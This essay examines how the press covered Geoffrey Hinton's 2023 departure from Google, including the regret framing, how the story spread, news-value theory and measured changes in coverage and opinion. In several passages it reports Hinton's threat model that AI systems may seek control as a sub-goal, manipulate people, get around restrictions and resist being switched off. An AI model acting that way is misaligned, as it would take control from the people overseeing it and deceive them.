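Hinton's language became darker in 2026. In January he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", now that it was extremely dangerous and people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* reported this as regret in its first sentence. The summary above the article, which the site labels as AI-generated, says more bluntly that Hinton "regrets creating AI". Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026), an online summary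 of the interview, likened him to a man delivering a verdict on his own life's work.

Their interpretation is understandable, and this statement comes closer than any of his others to the sentence in the Times. But Hinton did not say that he had been wrong to do his life's work. He was sad about a combination of things, including other people's behaviour, and presumably he would be less sad about that work if governments and companies were spending heavily on making it safe.

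In November he went further in one respect, raising the possibility that developing AI had been a mistake for humanity. He had previously said only that things might turn out badly. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quotes him as saying the words in its title about AI, and also reports his view that there is still time. But he said "might", and he was talking about what "we" should have done. A person can believe that the world would be better off without an invention and also believe that the inventor acted reasonably, as the doctor in the example above might wish that nobody had developed the drug.

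Two weeks later, Channel 4 News published an interview by Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, in which Hinton said there was a significant chance that AI would exterminate humanity. He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not trying nearly hard enough. He also wondered whether someone worried about safety should work for a company like Anthropic, hoping it would get there first, or try to slow everything down. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow down. Google had offered him a version of the first option in 2023, and he had turned it down, though by his own account mostly because he was old.

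### Did he resign in regret?

Since 2024, Hinton has denied feeling guilty about his work whenever interviewers have asked him about regret. He has expressed sorrow at how it may turn out, cautiously at the Nobel announcement and plainly on Newsnight. He has expressed worry about the future in all his interviews since May 2023, when he told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months.

"Resigned in regret" also suggests that regret caused the resignation, a connection Hinton doesn't make in any of these interviews. Regret would have been a strange reason to go, since most of the work he might regret was decades old, other people were carrying it on, and leaving Google would not undo it. Worry was a better reason, because a warning might still change what governments and companies did next. Metz's sentence about a part of Hinton regretting his work may well be a fair report of his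 mood that week, but it does not explain why he left. He retired at about the age he had planned to, and chose the date so that he could warn about AI without drawing a Google salary.

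## How did the story spread, and why did so many newsrooms run it?

On the night the Times article appeared, the story was already running in New Zealand. RNZ's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023) is timestamped 2:07 pm on Tuesday 2 May, just after 10 pm on Monday in New York. RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, took the story from the BBC, which had interviewed Hinton earlier that Monday.

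Many early versions involved no interview. A newsroom can retell a rival's scoop as long as it gives credit, and one person can do it in about an hour. Fortune published its version on 1 May. *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*, in Bangladesh's Daily Star, credited "US media" and the Times. Hypebeast, a streetwear site, ran *“Godfather of AI” Resigns From Role At Google*, which mentioned Hinton's doctorate in Edinburgh and named the two students who built the 2012 network with him.

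Newsrooms introduced mistakes by copying the story quickly. The Daily Star reported that Hinton had told the Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". Those words come from the pause letter, which Metz had quoted and Hinton had not signed. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* said that he had announced his resignation in a statement, but he had given an interview. It also said that he "now regretted his work", while Metz had written that "a part of him" did.

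Better evidence about the regret existed that same day. In an interview that ran in Australia as The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), Lazarus asked Hinton directly whether he regretted his lifetime's work. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton replied, and he called the decision wise at the time, though it might turn out to be unfortunate. He drew nearly the same distinction at the Nobel announcement 17 months later. The article is dated 6 May, five days after the regret first made headlines.

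### Ten days of interviews

Hinton had arranged to speak to more than one outlet before the news broke. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review met him at his house in north London four days before the announcement, according to the Korean translation in happist's *AI 대부, 제프리 힌튼이 인공지능을 두려워하는 이유를 설명하는 제프리 힌튼 인터뷰* (2023). Lazarus, whose interview began minutes after the Times published, must also have arranged it beforehand.

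In an interview on Monday 1 May, the BBC asked Hinton to expand on his remark about bad actors. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, which are steps a system sets itself on the way to the goal a person has given it. One such step, Hinton said, might be "I need to get more power". He also said that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term. He gave retirement as a reason for leaving on the story's first day, telling the BBC that he was 75 and it was time to retire.

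He spoke to Lazarus on Monday too, and gave the two figures missing from the Times article. He said machines at least as capable as people might be 20 years away, or five. When asked how likely AI was to kill billions of people, he at first refused to give a number. He then offered what he called a very sloppy version of Pascal, saying that if there are two possible outcomes and you understand very little, you should say 50 percent. That figure is more an admission of ignorance than an estimate, and it is well above the 10 to 20 percent he gave later.

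In Heaven's article, which appeared on Tuesday 2 May, Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that Putin would not hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* reported that Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper the same day that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", so the comparison with a whistleblower came partly from Hinton himself. He also made a new claim on CNN, that a machine much smarter than people would be good at manipulating them, because it would have learned that from them, and that it could program its way around any restrictions. He repeated part of this on Tuesday to Marco Werman of the radio programme The World, whom Deseret News quoted.

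On Wednesday 3 May, at MIT Technology Review's conference, Hinton said that a machine that could not pull levers itself could still "get us to pull levers". According to Brown, he also described the technical task as ensuring that machines smarter than humans still do things that benefit humans, in a world where some people want to build robot soldiers.

On Thursday 4 May, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) summarised a more political interview in the Guardian. Hinton called himself a socialist and said Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect in a capitalist system, which obliged it to serve its shareholders rather than everybody. His praise was more guarded than in his tweet three days earlier that Google had "acted very responsibly".

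On Friday 5 May, Hinton spoke to PBS and Reuters. *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, the PBS transcript published by Bennett and Cuevas, has the clearest version of the argument he had begun on the BBC. If you want to get to the airport, he said, you create a sub-goal of finding a taxi. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a system that plans well will identify control as a useful sub-goal. Nobody needs to tell it to seek power, and it doesn't need to dislike people. This argument and the one about manipulation give a reason, missing from the Times article, why people might not be able to switch such a system off.

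The argument depends on future systems pursuing goals over long stretches with little supervision, which chatbots in May 2023 did not do. Lazarus pressed Hinton on whether such systems would necessarily want more power. Hinton replied that if several systems competed, evolution would favor the one that made the most copies of itself. This separate argument is more speculative because it requires machines that copy themselves and compete. When Lazarus asked why people could not just unplug a dangerous AI, Hinton jokingly paraphrased HAL, the murderous computer in 2001: A Space Odyssey, which didn't answer the question.

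The claim that spread most widely came from the Reuters interview, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). Hinton said he would not like to devalue climate change, which he also considered a huge risk, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He reasoned that we know how to address climate change, by no longer burning carbon, but nobody knows what to do about AI. He also called a pause in research "utterly unrealistic".

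The climate comparison had become part of Hinton's introduction by Tuesday 9 May, when PBS published his interview with Hari Sreenivasan for Amanpour and Company. In the interview, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he proposed treating unlabelled AI videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in jail for making one. He guessed that 99 percent of the money in AI went into developing it and 1 percent into its dangers, and said the split should be closer to half and half. He also complained that everybody wanted "to try and spin the story" into one about Google doing bad things.

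Hinton repeated much of what he said across his interviews in these ten days, but each newsroom could still present the conversation as its own. He told Lazarus, CNN, The World and the Guardian that there are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He told Lazarus and PBS that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke such good English.

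Two rough figures indicate the demand for Hinton's time. He told the Guardian that he had received a request to talk every two minutes since the announcement. Toronto Life reported that he had received more than a thousand interview requests over several months. At one every two minutes, a thousand requests would take only about 33 hours, so the first figure must describe a short peak, include calls from politicians and businessmen, or be an exaggeration.

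### Who made it a story about extinction?

Fortune published at least five articles about Hinton between 1 and 8 May, and they show how its account of the danger changed. On Monday 1 May, the danger was bad actors. At 7:55 the next morning, Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, described AI setting itself objectives such as gaining power. On Thursday, the headline of Hamilton (2023), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, included the question "How do we survive that?" The following Monday, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) ranked AI above climate change.

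The emphasis therefore shifted within about a day, when newsrooms stopped rewriting the Times article and began to use what Hinton was telling other interviewers. Articles that relied on Metz kept his order of dangers. DW, for instance, mentioned convincing hoaxes in the summary beneath its headline on 2 May. Even a week later, the technology reporter Casey Newton, working from the Times article, listed Hinton's concerns as misinformation, lost jobs and killer robots.

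Hinton himself did most to shift the focus to the existential threat. On PBS he listed fake news, polarisation and unemployment, said that many other people were talking about those, and then turned to "the risk that I want to talk about", which was AI taking control from people. He told Sreenivasan that he had mainly been talking about the existential threat. Heaven's interview took place before the Times article appeared and was already about machines overtaking people, which supports Hinton's later recollection that he had meant to concentrate on the existential threat from the start. However, his interview with Wired on 8 May presented AI-generated disinformation as his most pressing worry.

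Editors then made Hinton's statements stronger. He first described the "nightmare scenario" on the BBC as an example of what a malicious person might do with robots, but Taylor's headline left that person out. Six days later, Daniel described a different danger, in which people use chatbots like ChatGPT to seek power, and followed it with a quotation from the Times as if it came from the same interview. By the time Hinton spoke to PBS, he had also left out the malicious person, so Taylor's version was at least closer to the argument he was moving toward.

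The climate remark changed in a similar way. Hinton said AI "might end up being more urgent", and the Reuters headline kept the hedge, as "may", along with the quotation marks. Insurance Journal (2023) reprinted the Reuters text. Daniel's headline used "bigger", and the article claimed that climate change didn't even compare. Hinton's word, "urgent", concerns how soon people need to act. He had said nothing about which danger was bigger, and had taken care not to belittle climate change.

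News agencies sell the same article to many outlets, which may write their own headlines, so the effect of editors' choices is fairly easy to isolate. WHYY, Philadelphia's public broadcaster, ran Hamilton's Associated Press explainer as *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. Editors were entirely responsible for the difference between that headline, which suggests a list, and Fortune's, which suggests a disaster.

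Fox Business' *'Godfather of artificial intelligence' says AI is close to being smarter* quoted the CNN interview, in which Hinton talked of machines "getting control over us", under a headline saying that AI could end humanity. The Independent's *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google* ran with 48 seconds of video, and the BBC's written story did not use the phrase "existential risk". Neither headline misrepresents Hinton, who had told Lazarus on Monday that there was a significant chance of AI wiping out humanity. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023) is harder to defend. It combined his views with a survey of AI researchers and stressed how destructive AI might be, whereas on PBS he used the nuclear comparison to argue for hope, since even enemies had worked together to avoid a nuclear war.

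### What made it news

In 2001 the British journalism scholars Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill concluded that to become news, a story must generally meet one or more of a set of requirements, such as involving powerful people or causing surprise. Their 2017 paper, *What is news?*, tested the list against a new sample of published stories and revised it to 15 news values, which Zamith defines briefly for students in *News Values*. The podcast Bite Size Comms includes newer entries such as striking pictures and the likelihood that people will share a story online.

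The table applies the list to Hinton's resignation and to a hypothetical story in which he stays in his job and repeats an earlier concern.

| News value | Hinton resigns | A scientist repeats a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The Times had it first; interviewers then got their own quotations | None, since he has said it before |
| Bad news | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict | An apparent quarrel with Google, which he denied | Some, if colleagues disagree |
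| Surprise | A founder of the field turns on its direction | None |
| Audio-visuals | He agreed to television interviews | Only if someone films him |
| Shareability | A nickname, a resignation and regret fit in one line | Low |
| Entertainment | A life story with an Oppenheimer quotation | Little |
| Drama | He gives up a post and a salary | None |
| Follow-up | Continues months of chatbot news and the pause letter | The same, more weakly |
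| Power elite | Google, and soon the White House | Google, if he works there |
| Relevance | Millions of people were trying chatbots | The same |
| Magnitude | Everyone, if he is right | The same |
| Celebrity | Famous in his field, with a memorable nickname | The same |
| Good news | No | No |
| The outlet's own agenda | MIT Technology Review had him on its conference stage | Varies |

The rows about the danger itself (bad news, relevance and magnitude) are the same in both columns. The resignation added surprise, drama, a hint of conflict and exclusivity. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that people take notice because they rarely see anyone in this debate change sides.

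In late March, while still at Google, Hinton told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. That was a stronger statement than anything Metz quoted five weeks later. It attracted some attention, but nothing like the request every two minutes that followed his resignation. Once he had resigned, CBS News used the interview again, mentioning it in the summary of *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google* (2023).

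The comparison is imperfect because the pause letter had come out in the meantime, and because Hinton had said "not inconceivable" with a laugh, in answer to a question. The list also has limits. Harcup and O'Neill worked from stories that newspapers had printed, so they could not examine what editors rejected, and with 15 values to choose from, it is hard to think of a published story that meets none of them. The list is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a story, as here, than for predicting whether a single one will run.

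### Key events and news waves

News values can explain why an editor chose the story on 1 May, but they explain less well why the same editor ran another on 4 May and a third on 8 May. The German researchers Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier proposed in the 1990s that some occurrences act as key events. After a prominent accident or disaster, newspapers report more on similar ones, even when these have not become more frequent. If a terrible lorry crash happens in April, a minor one that would have made a local paper in March gets national attention in May, because editors now see it as part of a pattern.

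If Hinton's resignation was a key event, newsrooms should have paid more attention afterwards to other people's warnings about AI, including those of less famous researchers, and that attention should have outlasted interest in Hinton himself. The idea is hard to apply here because it requires similar events to stay about as common as before, and warnings about AI were becoming more common anyway.

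Peter Vasterman, a Dutch media researcher, described a shorter-lived process, the self-reinforcing news wave. One event starts it, and then newsrooms react to one another. Each report makes the next easier to justify, and reporters seek reactions, which they then treat as news. On this account, coverage should rise steeply, include many stories about the coverage itself, and decline once reporters run out of new angles, whether or not the danger has changed.

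Outlets often built on each other's coverage in the first ten days. Taylor's article used the BBC's interview, Fox Business used CNN's, and Daniel used those of Reuters, the BBC, CNN and the Times. Daniel also reported that the rapper Snoop Dogg had mentioned Hinton's warning and that Hinton had told Wired, "Snoop gets it." Here the press was covering Hinton's response to a comment on his own warning, a clear example of the pattern Vasterman describes. On 27 May, Allyn (2023), in *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, still presented the departure to NPR's listeners as something that had just happened.

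Newsrooms weren't only reacting to each other's coverage. Hinton kept supplying new material, and on 4 May the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House to discuss AI safety. PBS opened its segment with that meeting and came to Hinton second. A newsroom that ran three AI stories that week could have had a good reason for each. Telling a temporary wave of coverage from a lasting change would take article counts over several months, because the two would differ mainly after May.

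### Complaints about the coverage

Critics thought much of this reporting was science fiction. Columbia Journalism Review's examples of alarmist coverage included a headline about the "Godfather of AI" saying that AI could kill humans. Felix Simon told the magazine that sensational stories drew attention away from more pressing questions, such as newsrooms' future dependence on large technology companies. Jenna Burrell called the supposed sentience of chatbots a red herring.

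Hinton would agree with Burrell about sentience, at least as a topic for interviews. When PBS asked whether a machine would need to be sentient to want power, he said he didn't want to confuse the issue, and he gave Sreenivasan much the same answer. His argument about sub-goals applies equally to a machine that feels nothing. This only partly answers the charge of science fiction, because a reader who saw the headline without the argument would have little to picture except a robot from a film.

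Hinton answered the charge of distraction by telling PBS that the other risks were very important, that people should work on those too, and that he just wanted to add the risk of machines taking over. That is a reasonable answer from a scientist, whose colleagues can study the other dangers, but it is less satisfactory for a front page, where space is limited. He also argued that countries might cooperate more easily on this risk than on fake videos, because no government wants machines to take over, while some politicians find fake videos useful.

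Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed the economics of publishing more than the judgement of individual reporters. She told Columbia Journalism Review that advertising had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk, and editors felt they had to cover every angle of a subject to get search traffic. Her explanation fits the 1 May rewrites well, since retelling a scoop costs very little, but it fits the long PBS interviews less well.

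Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book about the media's turn against the big technology companies, calls the whole period a panic. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* collects her evidence that pessimistic stories attract readers. A Guardian writer said an article on the worst that AI might do had five times as many readers as its companion article on the best. In a sample of British headlines from early 2023, only 13 percent concerned helpful or other positive uses of AI. The readership figure compares only two articles. The British sample is stronger evidence, and it suggests that coverage was already gloomy before Hinton resigned.

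Journalists she interviewed defended the coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that one of the main functions of news is to hold people to account, and that congratulating a company doesn't do that. Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, argued that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones.

Weiss-Blatt mainly complains that reporters quote warnings without describing the movements behind them, especially effective altruism, whose wealthy supporters have paid for a great deal of work on AI risk. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for it. The question of money gives little reason to doubt Hinton, since the company that had been paying him was building the technology. Her criticism has some force on the question of ideas. Hinton traced his alarm to his own recent work, but Bostrom had described the danger two decades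 earlier, and the two men had talked about AI in 2015. Readers could easily have mistaken an old argument for a new discovery of Hinton's.

The following week, Newton described a different difficulty in Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*. Reporters normally deal with uncertainty by talking to many experts, but the experts on AI disagreed about almost everything. Hinton feared disaster, while Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, thought that good actors with AI could deal with the bad ones. Criticism of social media after the 2016 American election concerned harm that people believed had already happened, whereas the harm from AI was mostly a forecast. Newton wrote that such a risk does not fit easily into business reporting, and he wondered whether a reporter who took it seriously should mention it in every article about a new product.

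A resignation removes much of that difficulty. It happens on a particular day to a particular person, and a reporter can confirm it with a phone call without deciding whether Hinton or Schmidhuber is right. Newton added a paragraph to his newsletter's "About" page saying that fears of massive disruption from AI might be justified, then covered Google's product announcements that Wednesday.

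## How much did coverage and public opinion change, and how much of that was due to Hinton?

News coverage of AI had been growing steeply for months before Hinton left Google. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, about 3.6 times as many. Measuring how much attention Hinton brought to AI in May therefore requires estimating how much it would have received without him.

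### What researchers counted

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed comparison, and covers the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The researchers searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India, for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" in articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI.

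In their abstract they write that media attention rose tenfold. A little over sixfold is the safer figure, based on their monthly averages of 132 articles before the launch and 842 after it. Five of the six months after the launch came before Hinton's resignation.

They also measured how often the articles mentioned danger. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, which linguists call semantic frames. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI images is labelled "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became about three times as common relative to everything else. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and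 about two-thirds of those from after it.

The number of articles about AI grew more than the share that used danger-related language. Multiplying the percentages by the numbers of articles gives roughly 300 articles with such language in the first six months and 2,260 in the second. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the second figure would still have been about 1,900, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

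These figures are little help in judging Hinton's effect, because the second period runs from December to May and he resigned in its last month. A six-month average can't show whether the danger-related share rose in January, when teachers were worrying about cheating, or in May. The sample also excludes The New York Times, which charges for access, so it doesn't include Metz's article, although it could include retellings on free sites. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the clearest trends, especially the growth in coverage, to ChatGPT's release, though they note that their method can't formally establish a cause.

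In the sentences they read, much of the increase in mentions of danger came from specific abuses such as fraud and from vague references to "AI risks" with no particular harm specified. The number of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, rose from 15 to 100, but their share of coverage stayed at about 1.9 percent. This is some evidence that machines overtaking people had not become the main story by the end of May, although a reporter could describe Hinton's fears at length without using the term.

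*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study by researchers in Sweden, found a similar pattern when it sorted Swedish articles by the kind of risk they argued about. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks, including existential ones, increased only modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage of "regulation and security" rose sharply in the week of 7 May 2023. This topic includes risks and ethical problems as well as policy, so an article about Hinton's warning would probably belong there. Xian and colleagues suggest a link with the White House meeting of 4 May. They searched for "large language model", "LLM", "ChatGPT" and the names of several other models, and sorted the results by topic. The search produced 24,827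 English-language articles from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023.

Hinton's resignation fits the timing just as well. 7 May was a Sunday. If that date marks the start of the week, the surge came a few days after both events. If it marks the end, the week ran from 1 to 7 May and included both. The second reading fits the rest of their chart better, because it would put their February surge in the same week as the events they connect it with, Google's announcement of Bard and Microsoft's of the new Bing. Either way, a weekly count cannot separate the Monday announcement from the Thursday meeting.

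Xian and colleagues also found a much more positive tone than the Swedish team that studied the 18 news sites. Their software rated 66 percent of articles neutral and 28 percent positive. The difference is probably partly due to the roughly 3,000 items in their collection from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. The two studies also measured different things, since an article can describe a risk in neutral language.

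For existential risk in particular, the nearest thing to a count is Nerlich's (2023) survey of the British press, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. On 8 June 2023, she searched the newspaper database Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017. Around 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. That averages about one a month, which is very few for a national press.

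The people named in those British articles changed over the years. Bostrom appeared from the start, the astronomer Martin Rees became prominent in 2012 when he helped found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, and Elon Musk appeared often from 2015. Nerlich calls Hinton a new player in 2023, and writes that AI as an existential risk had become a major talking point by the end of May. But she gives no monthly figures, and her search would miss any story that described the danger in other words, such as the BBC's first written report on Hinton.

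### How big was Hinton's own story?

The strongest evidence for Hinton's effect comes from NewsWhip, a company that tracks how people respond to news on social media. Corzo (2023), in *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*, reported on 1 June that Metz's story had drawn more engagements, such as shares and comments, than any other article about AI so far that year. It had more than 88,000 and had produced the year's biggest spike in public interest to that point. A Reuters story about Musk's plan for a rival to ChatGPT had 61,000, and the leading story about the rapper Ice Cube calling AI music "demonic" had nearly 30,000.

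Earlier in the year, NewsWhip's *The brands that are winning the artificial intelligence race in 2023* (2023) had counted 293,600 articles about AI since January and 6.59 million engagements with them, about 22 per article. The major spike up to then, on 17 February, concerned Microsoft's Bing. Most articles about AI therefore drew very little engagement, and Metz's was an extreme exception.

The 88,000 engagements with Metz's article were about half of one percent of the more than 17 million that articles about AI received from January through the end of May. The average for all AI articles was roughly 113,000 a day. If most of the 88,000 came within a day or two, Metz's article alone came close to doubling the usual engagement, not counting other outlets' coverage of the story. Hinton's resignation was probably the biggest AI story of early May, but it accounted for very little of the attention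 people paid to AI that spring.

Corzo published only two days after the extinction statement, when people were still sharing articles about it, so the ranking may have changed later. Engagement also measures readers' reactions, including comments from people who think an article is nonsense, rather than the number of articles editors chose to run.

Any effect of the resignation is harder to see in what people looked up. *Coronation, chatbot, celebs* (Igordebraga, TheJoeBro64 and colleagues, 2023), a traffic report in Wikipedia's newsletter, lists the ten most-read articles on English Wikipedia each week. Views of the ChatGPT article fell 22 percent, from 2.15 million in the last full week of April to 1.68 million in the week of Hinton's announcement (30 April to 6 May). Hinton's own article was not in the top ten that week or the next. The tenth most-read article in the week of his announcement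 was George III, which had 928,040 views because of a Netflix series.

Hinton's page may have had many times its normal traffic without reaching the list. Still, the ranking suggests that he did not become a household name overnight and that his warning did not lead many new readers to look up ChatGPT. Interest in ChatGPT was already high and stayed high.

A daily series for "Hinton", or for "extinction" alongside "AI", would be more useful than any of these figures. None has turned up for May 2023, though the data needed to build one exist in Media Cloud, GDELT (a large database of world news) and Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a word relative to its peak. Ryazanov and colleagues include a Google Trends chart, but it covers "ChatGPT" and "AI".

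### A crowded month

Even a good count would have to deal with how much else happened in May 2023.

| Date | Event | Hinton's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | The New York Times reports Hinton's departure | His own announcement |
| 4 May | The heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic visit the White House | None, but some news programmes covered both together |
| 5 May | Reuters publishes his comparison of AI with climate change | His own interview |
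| 10 May | Google announces new AI products | None |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, testifies at a Senate hearing | None |
| 17 May | Reuters publishes a poll in which 61% see AI as a possible risk to humanity's future | None |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | He signed it |

Several of these events coincided with others. On the day of Altman's testimony, Musk told CNBC there was a chance that AI would go wrong and destroy humanity, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023). The Reuters report on the poll, as GDN Online printed it, cited Altman's testimony as evidence that lawmakers and AI companies were worried too. Hollywood's writers were also on strike that month, partly over AI.

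The extinction statement is the hardest to separate from Hinton. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a statement this short because more people might agree to it than to a long letter. Hundreds of people signed, including Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at it very carefully. Critics suspected the companies of seeking publicity or regulation that suited them.

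Reporters linked the statement to the resignation. Democracy Now!'s *Tech Experts Warn Against “Risk of Extinction from AI”* (2023), a short item from an American news programme, singles out Hinton among the signatories and adds that he had recently quit Google to warn about the technology. An automated count of articles naming Hinton would include this item, even though the news was the statement and the programme would almost certainly have run the item without him.

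It is possible to give Hinton too little credit, too. If his resignation made other scientists more willing to sign the statement, he was indirectly responsible for some of the coverage on 30 May, even where it doesn't name him. The center said at the time that people still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks from AI. A famous colleague speaking up four weeks earlier may have made it easier, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Hinton could probably have signed without resigning, since Hassabis signed while running Google's AI unit. The White House meeting with four chief executives is very unlikely to have depended on Hinton's resignation, because it took place on a Thursday and the article came out only that Monday.

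### Why a monthly total can't settle it

*2023 AI Flash Report* (Rollason, 2024) gives the monthly volume of articles and selected social media posts about AI in 2023. The figure was highest in May, at 83.2, compared with 67.6 in April and 73.4 in June. The chart shows these figures in hundreds, but the report also gives a count of 91,364 articles and posts about OpenAI and ChatGPT, which is more than the chart's total for the year would be in that unit. The proportions are therefore safer to use than the totals.

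The peak in coverage in the month of Hinton's resignation is weak evidence of his influence, because coverage had been growing at a similar rate since January. Volume grew by 24 percent from January to February, 22 percent from February to March, 18 percent from March to April and 23 percent from April to May. If it had continued to grow at the average rate of the previous three months, it would have reached about 82 in May, almost exactly the actual figure. On that assumption, there is no additional increase to attribute to Hinton, or to the White House, the Senate and the extinction statement.

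The answer is different if we assume that the figure would have kept rising by about ten points a month, as it did between January and April. It would then have reached between 77 and 78 in May, nearly six points below the actual figure. That excess is about 7 percent of the month's coverage, and Hinton's part can't be larger than that because all of May's events share it. Nobody can know how coverage would otherwise have grown, but this assumption may be the more realistic one, since rapid growth has to slow at some point.

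Hinton could still have had a substantial effect on editors, because his story could have replaced other AI stories without adding to the total. For example, a newspaper might have interviewed a scientist worried about AI on 2 May instead of reviewing a chatbot, which would have changed the content of its coverage but not the number of articles. The monthly totals also cannot separate the effect of the resignation from that of the extinction statement, and Rollason lists the two together on a single line of the year's key moments.

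By August the figure had fallen to 51.2, below its March level, and it did not pass 75 again until November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Some of the fall was probably seasonal, since August is a slow month for news, but the figures still look more like a temporary rise than a lasting increase from May onwards, at least for AI as a whole. Coverage of its dangers may have followed a different course.

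### What a daily count could show

A daily count could better isolate Hinton's effect because the first three days of May came before the White House meeting. A researcher would choose a fixed set of newspapers and count their articles about AI's dangers each day from the middle of April. They would also count articles on a comparison topic, perhaps new AI products, that should be subject to the same general interest in AI but be little affected by Hinton.

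Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newspapers ran 50 articles a day about AI's dangers in late April and 90 a day on 2 and 3 May, while articles about AI products rose 10 percent, from 100 a day to 110. If articles about AI's dangers had also risen 10 percent, there would have been 55 a day. Hinton would be the obvious explanation for most of the excess 35.

The researcher could then separate the extra articles that mention Hinton from those that don't. If 25 of the 35 mention him, those are coverage of Hinton. The other ten are more interesting because they might be warnings from other people that editors would have ignored the week before. Repeating the calculation around the Senate hearing on 16 May and the extinction statement on 30 May would show how the increase during Hinton's three days compares.

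The method has weaknesses. Reporters may have known about the White House meeting before it took place, in which case it could have affected coverage even in the first three days. Product stories might mention Hinton in passing, and newspapers reprint the same agency article, so the researcher would have to decide whether forty copies count as forty editorial decisions or one. After 4 May, the effects of different events overlap, and the calculation increasingly depends on guesses about how fast each effect faded. The method could still estimate the immediate effect, which monthly figures cannot.

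### Did more people think of AI as a danger?

The measure of opinion closest to Hinton's message comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks. It asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, without mentioning AI. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk from AI, but "technology" is too vague to count. The question suits a study of agenda-setting because it shows what comes to people's minds, rather than what they will agree to when a pollster suggests it.

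The share of respondents who named AI rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but the increase is 78 percent, since the new figure is 178 percent of the old one. The Observatory suggests that publicity about ChatGPT may be the reason. Hinton's resignation can't be the reason, because he was still at Google at the time, although his remark to CBS in March may have reached a few of the respondents.

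Otto, writing for the same organisation, reports that awareness was 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the most recent survey. Awareness therefore rose by more than five points in the four months before Hinton left, and by less than three in the twelve months after the April 2023 survey, a period that includes his resignation, all his interviews and the extinction statement.

Each survey had only about 300 respondents, so a difference of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. The rise before the resignation just reaches that threshold, and so does the later rise to 24 percent. The rise from 12 to 15 percent does not, and the true change over that year could have been zero or twice as large. Otto also calls the method rough, noting that some people don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't think the 24 percent means much by itself.

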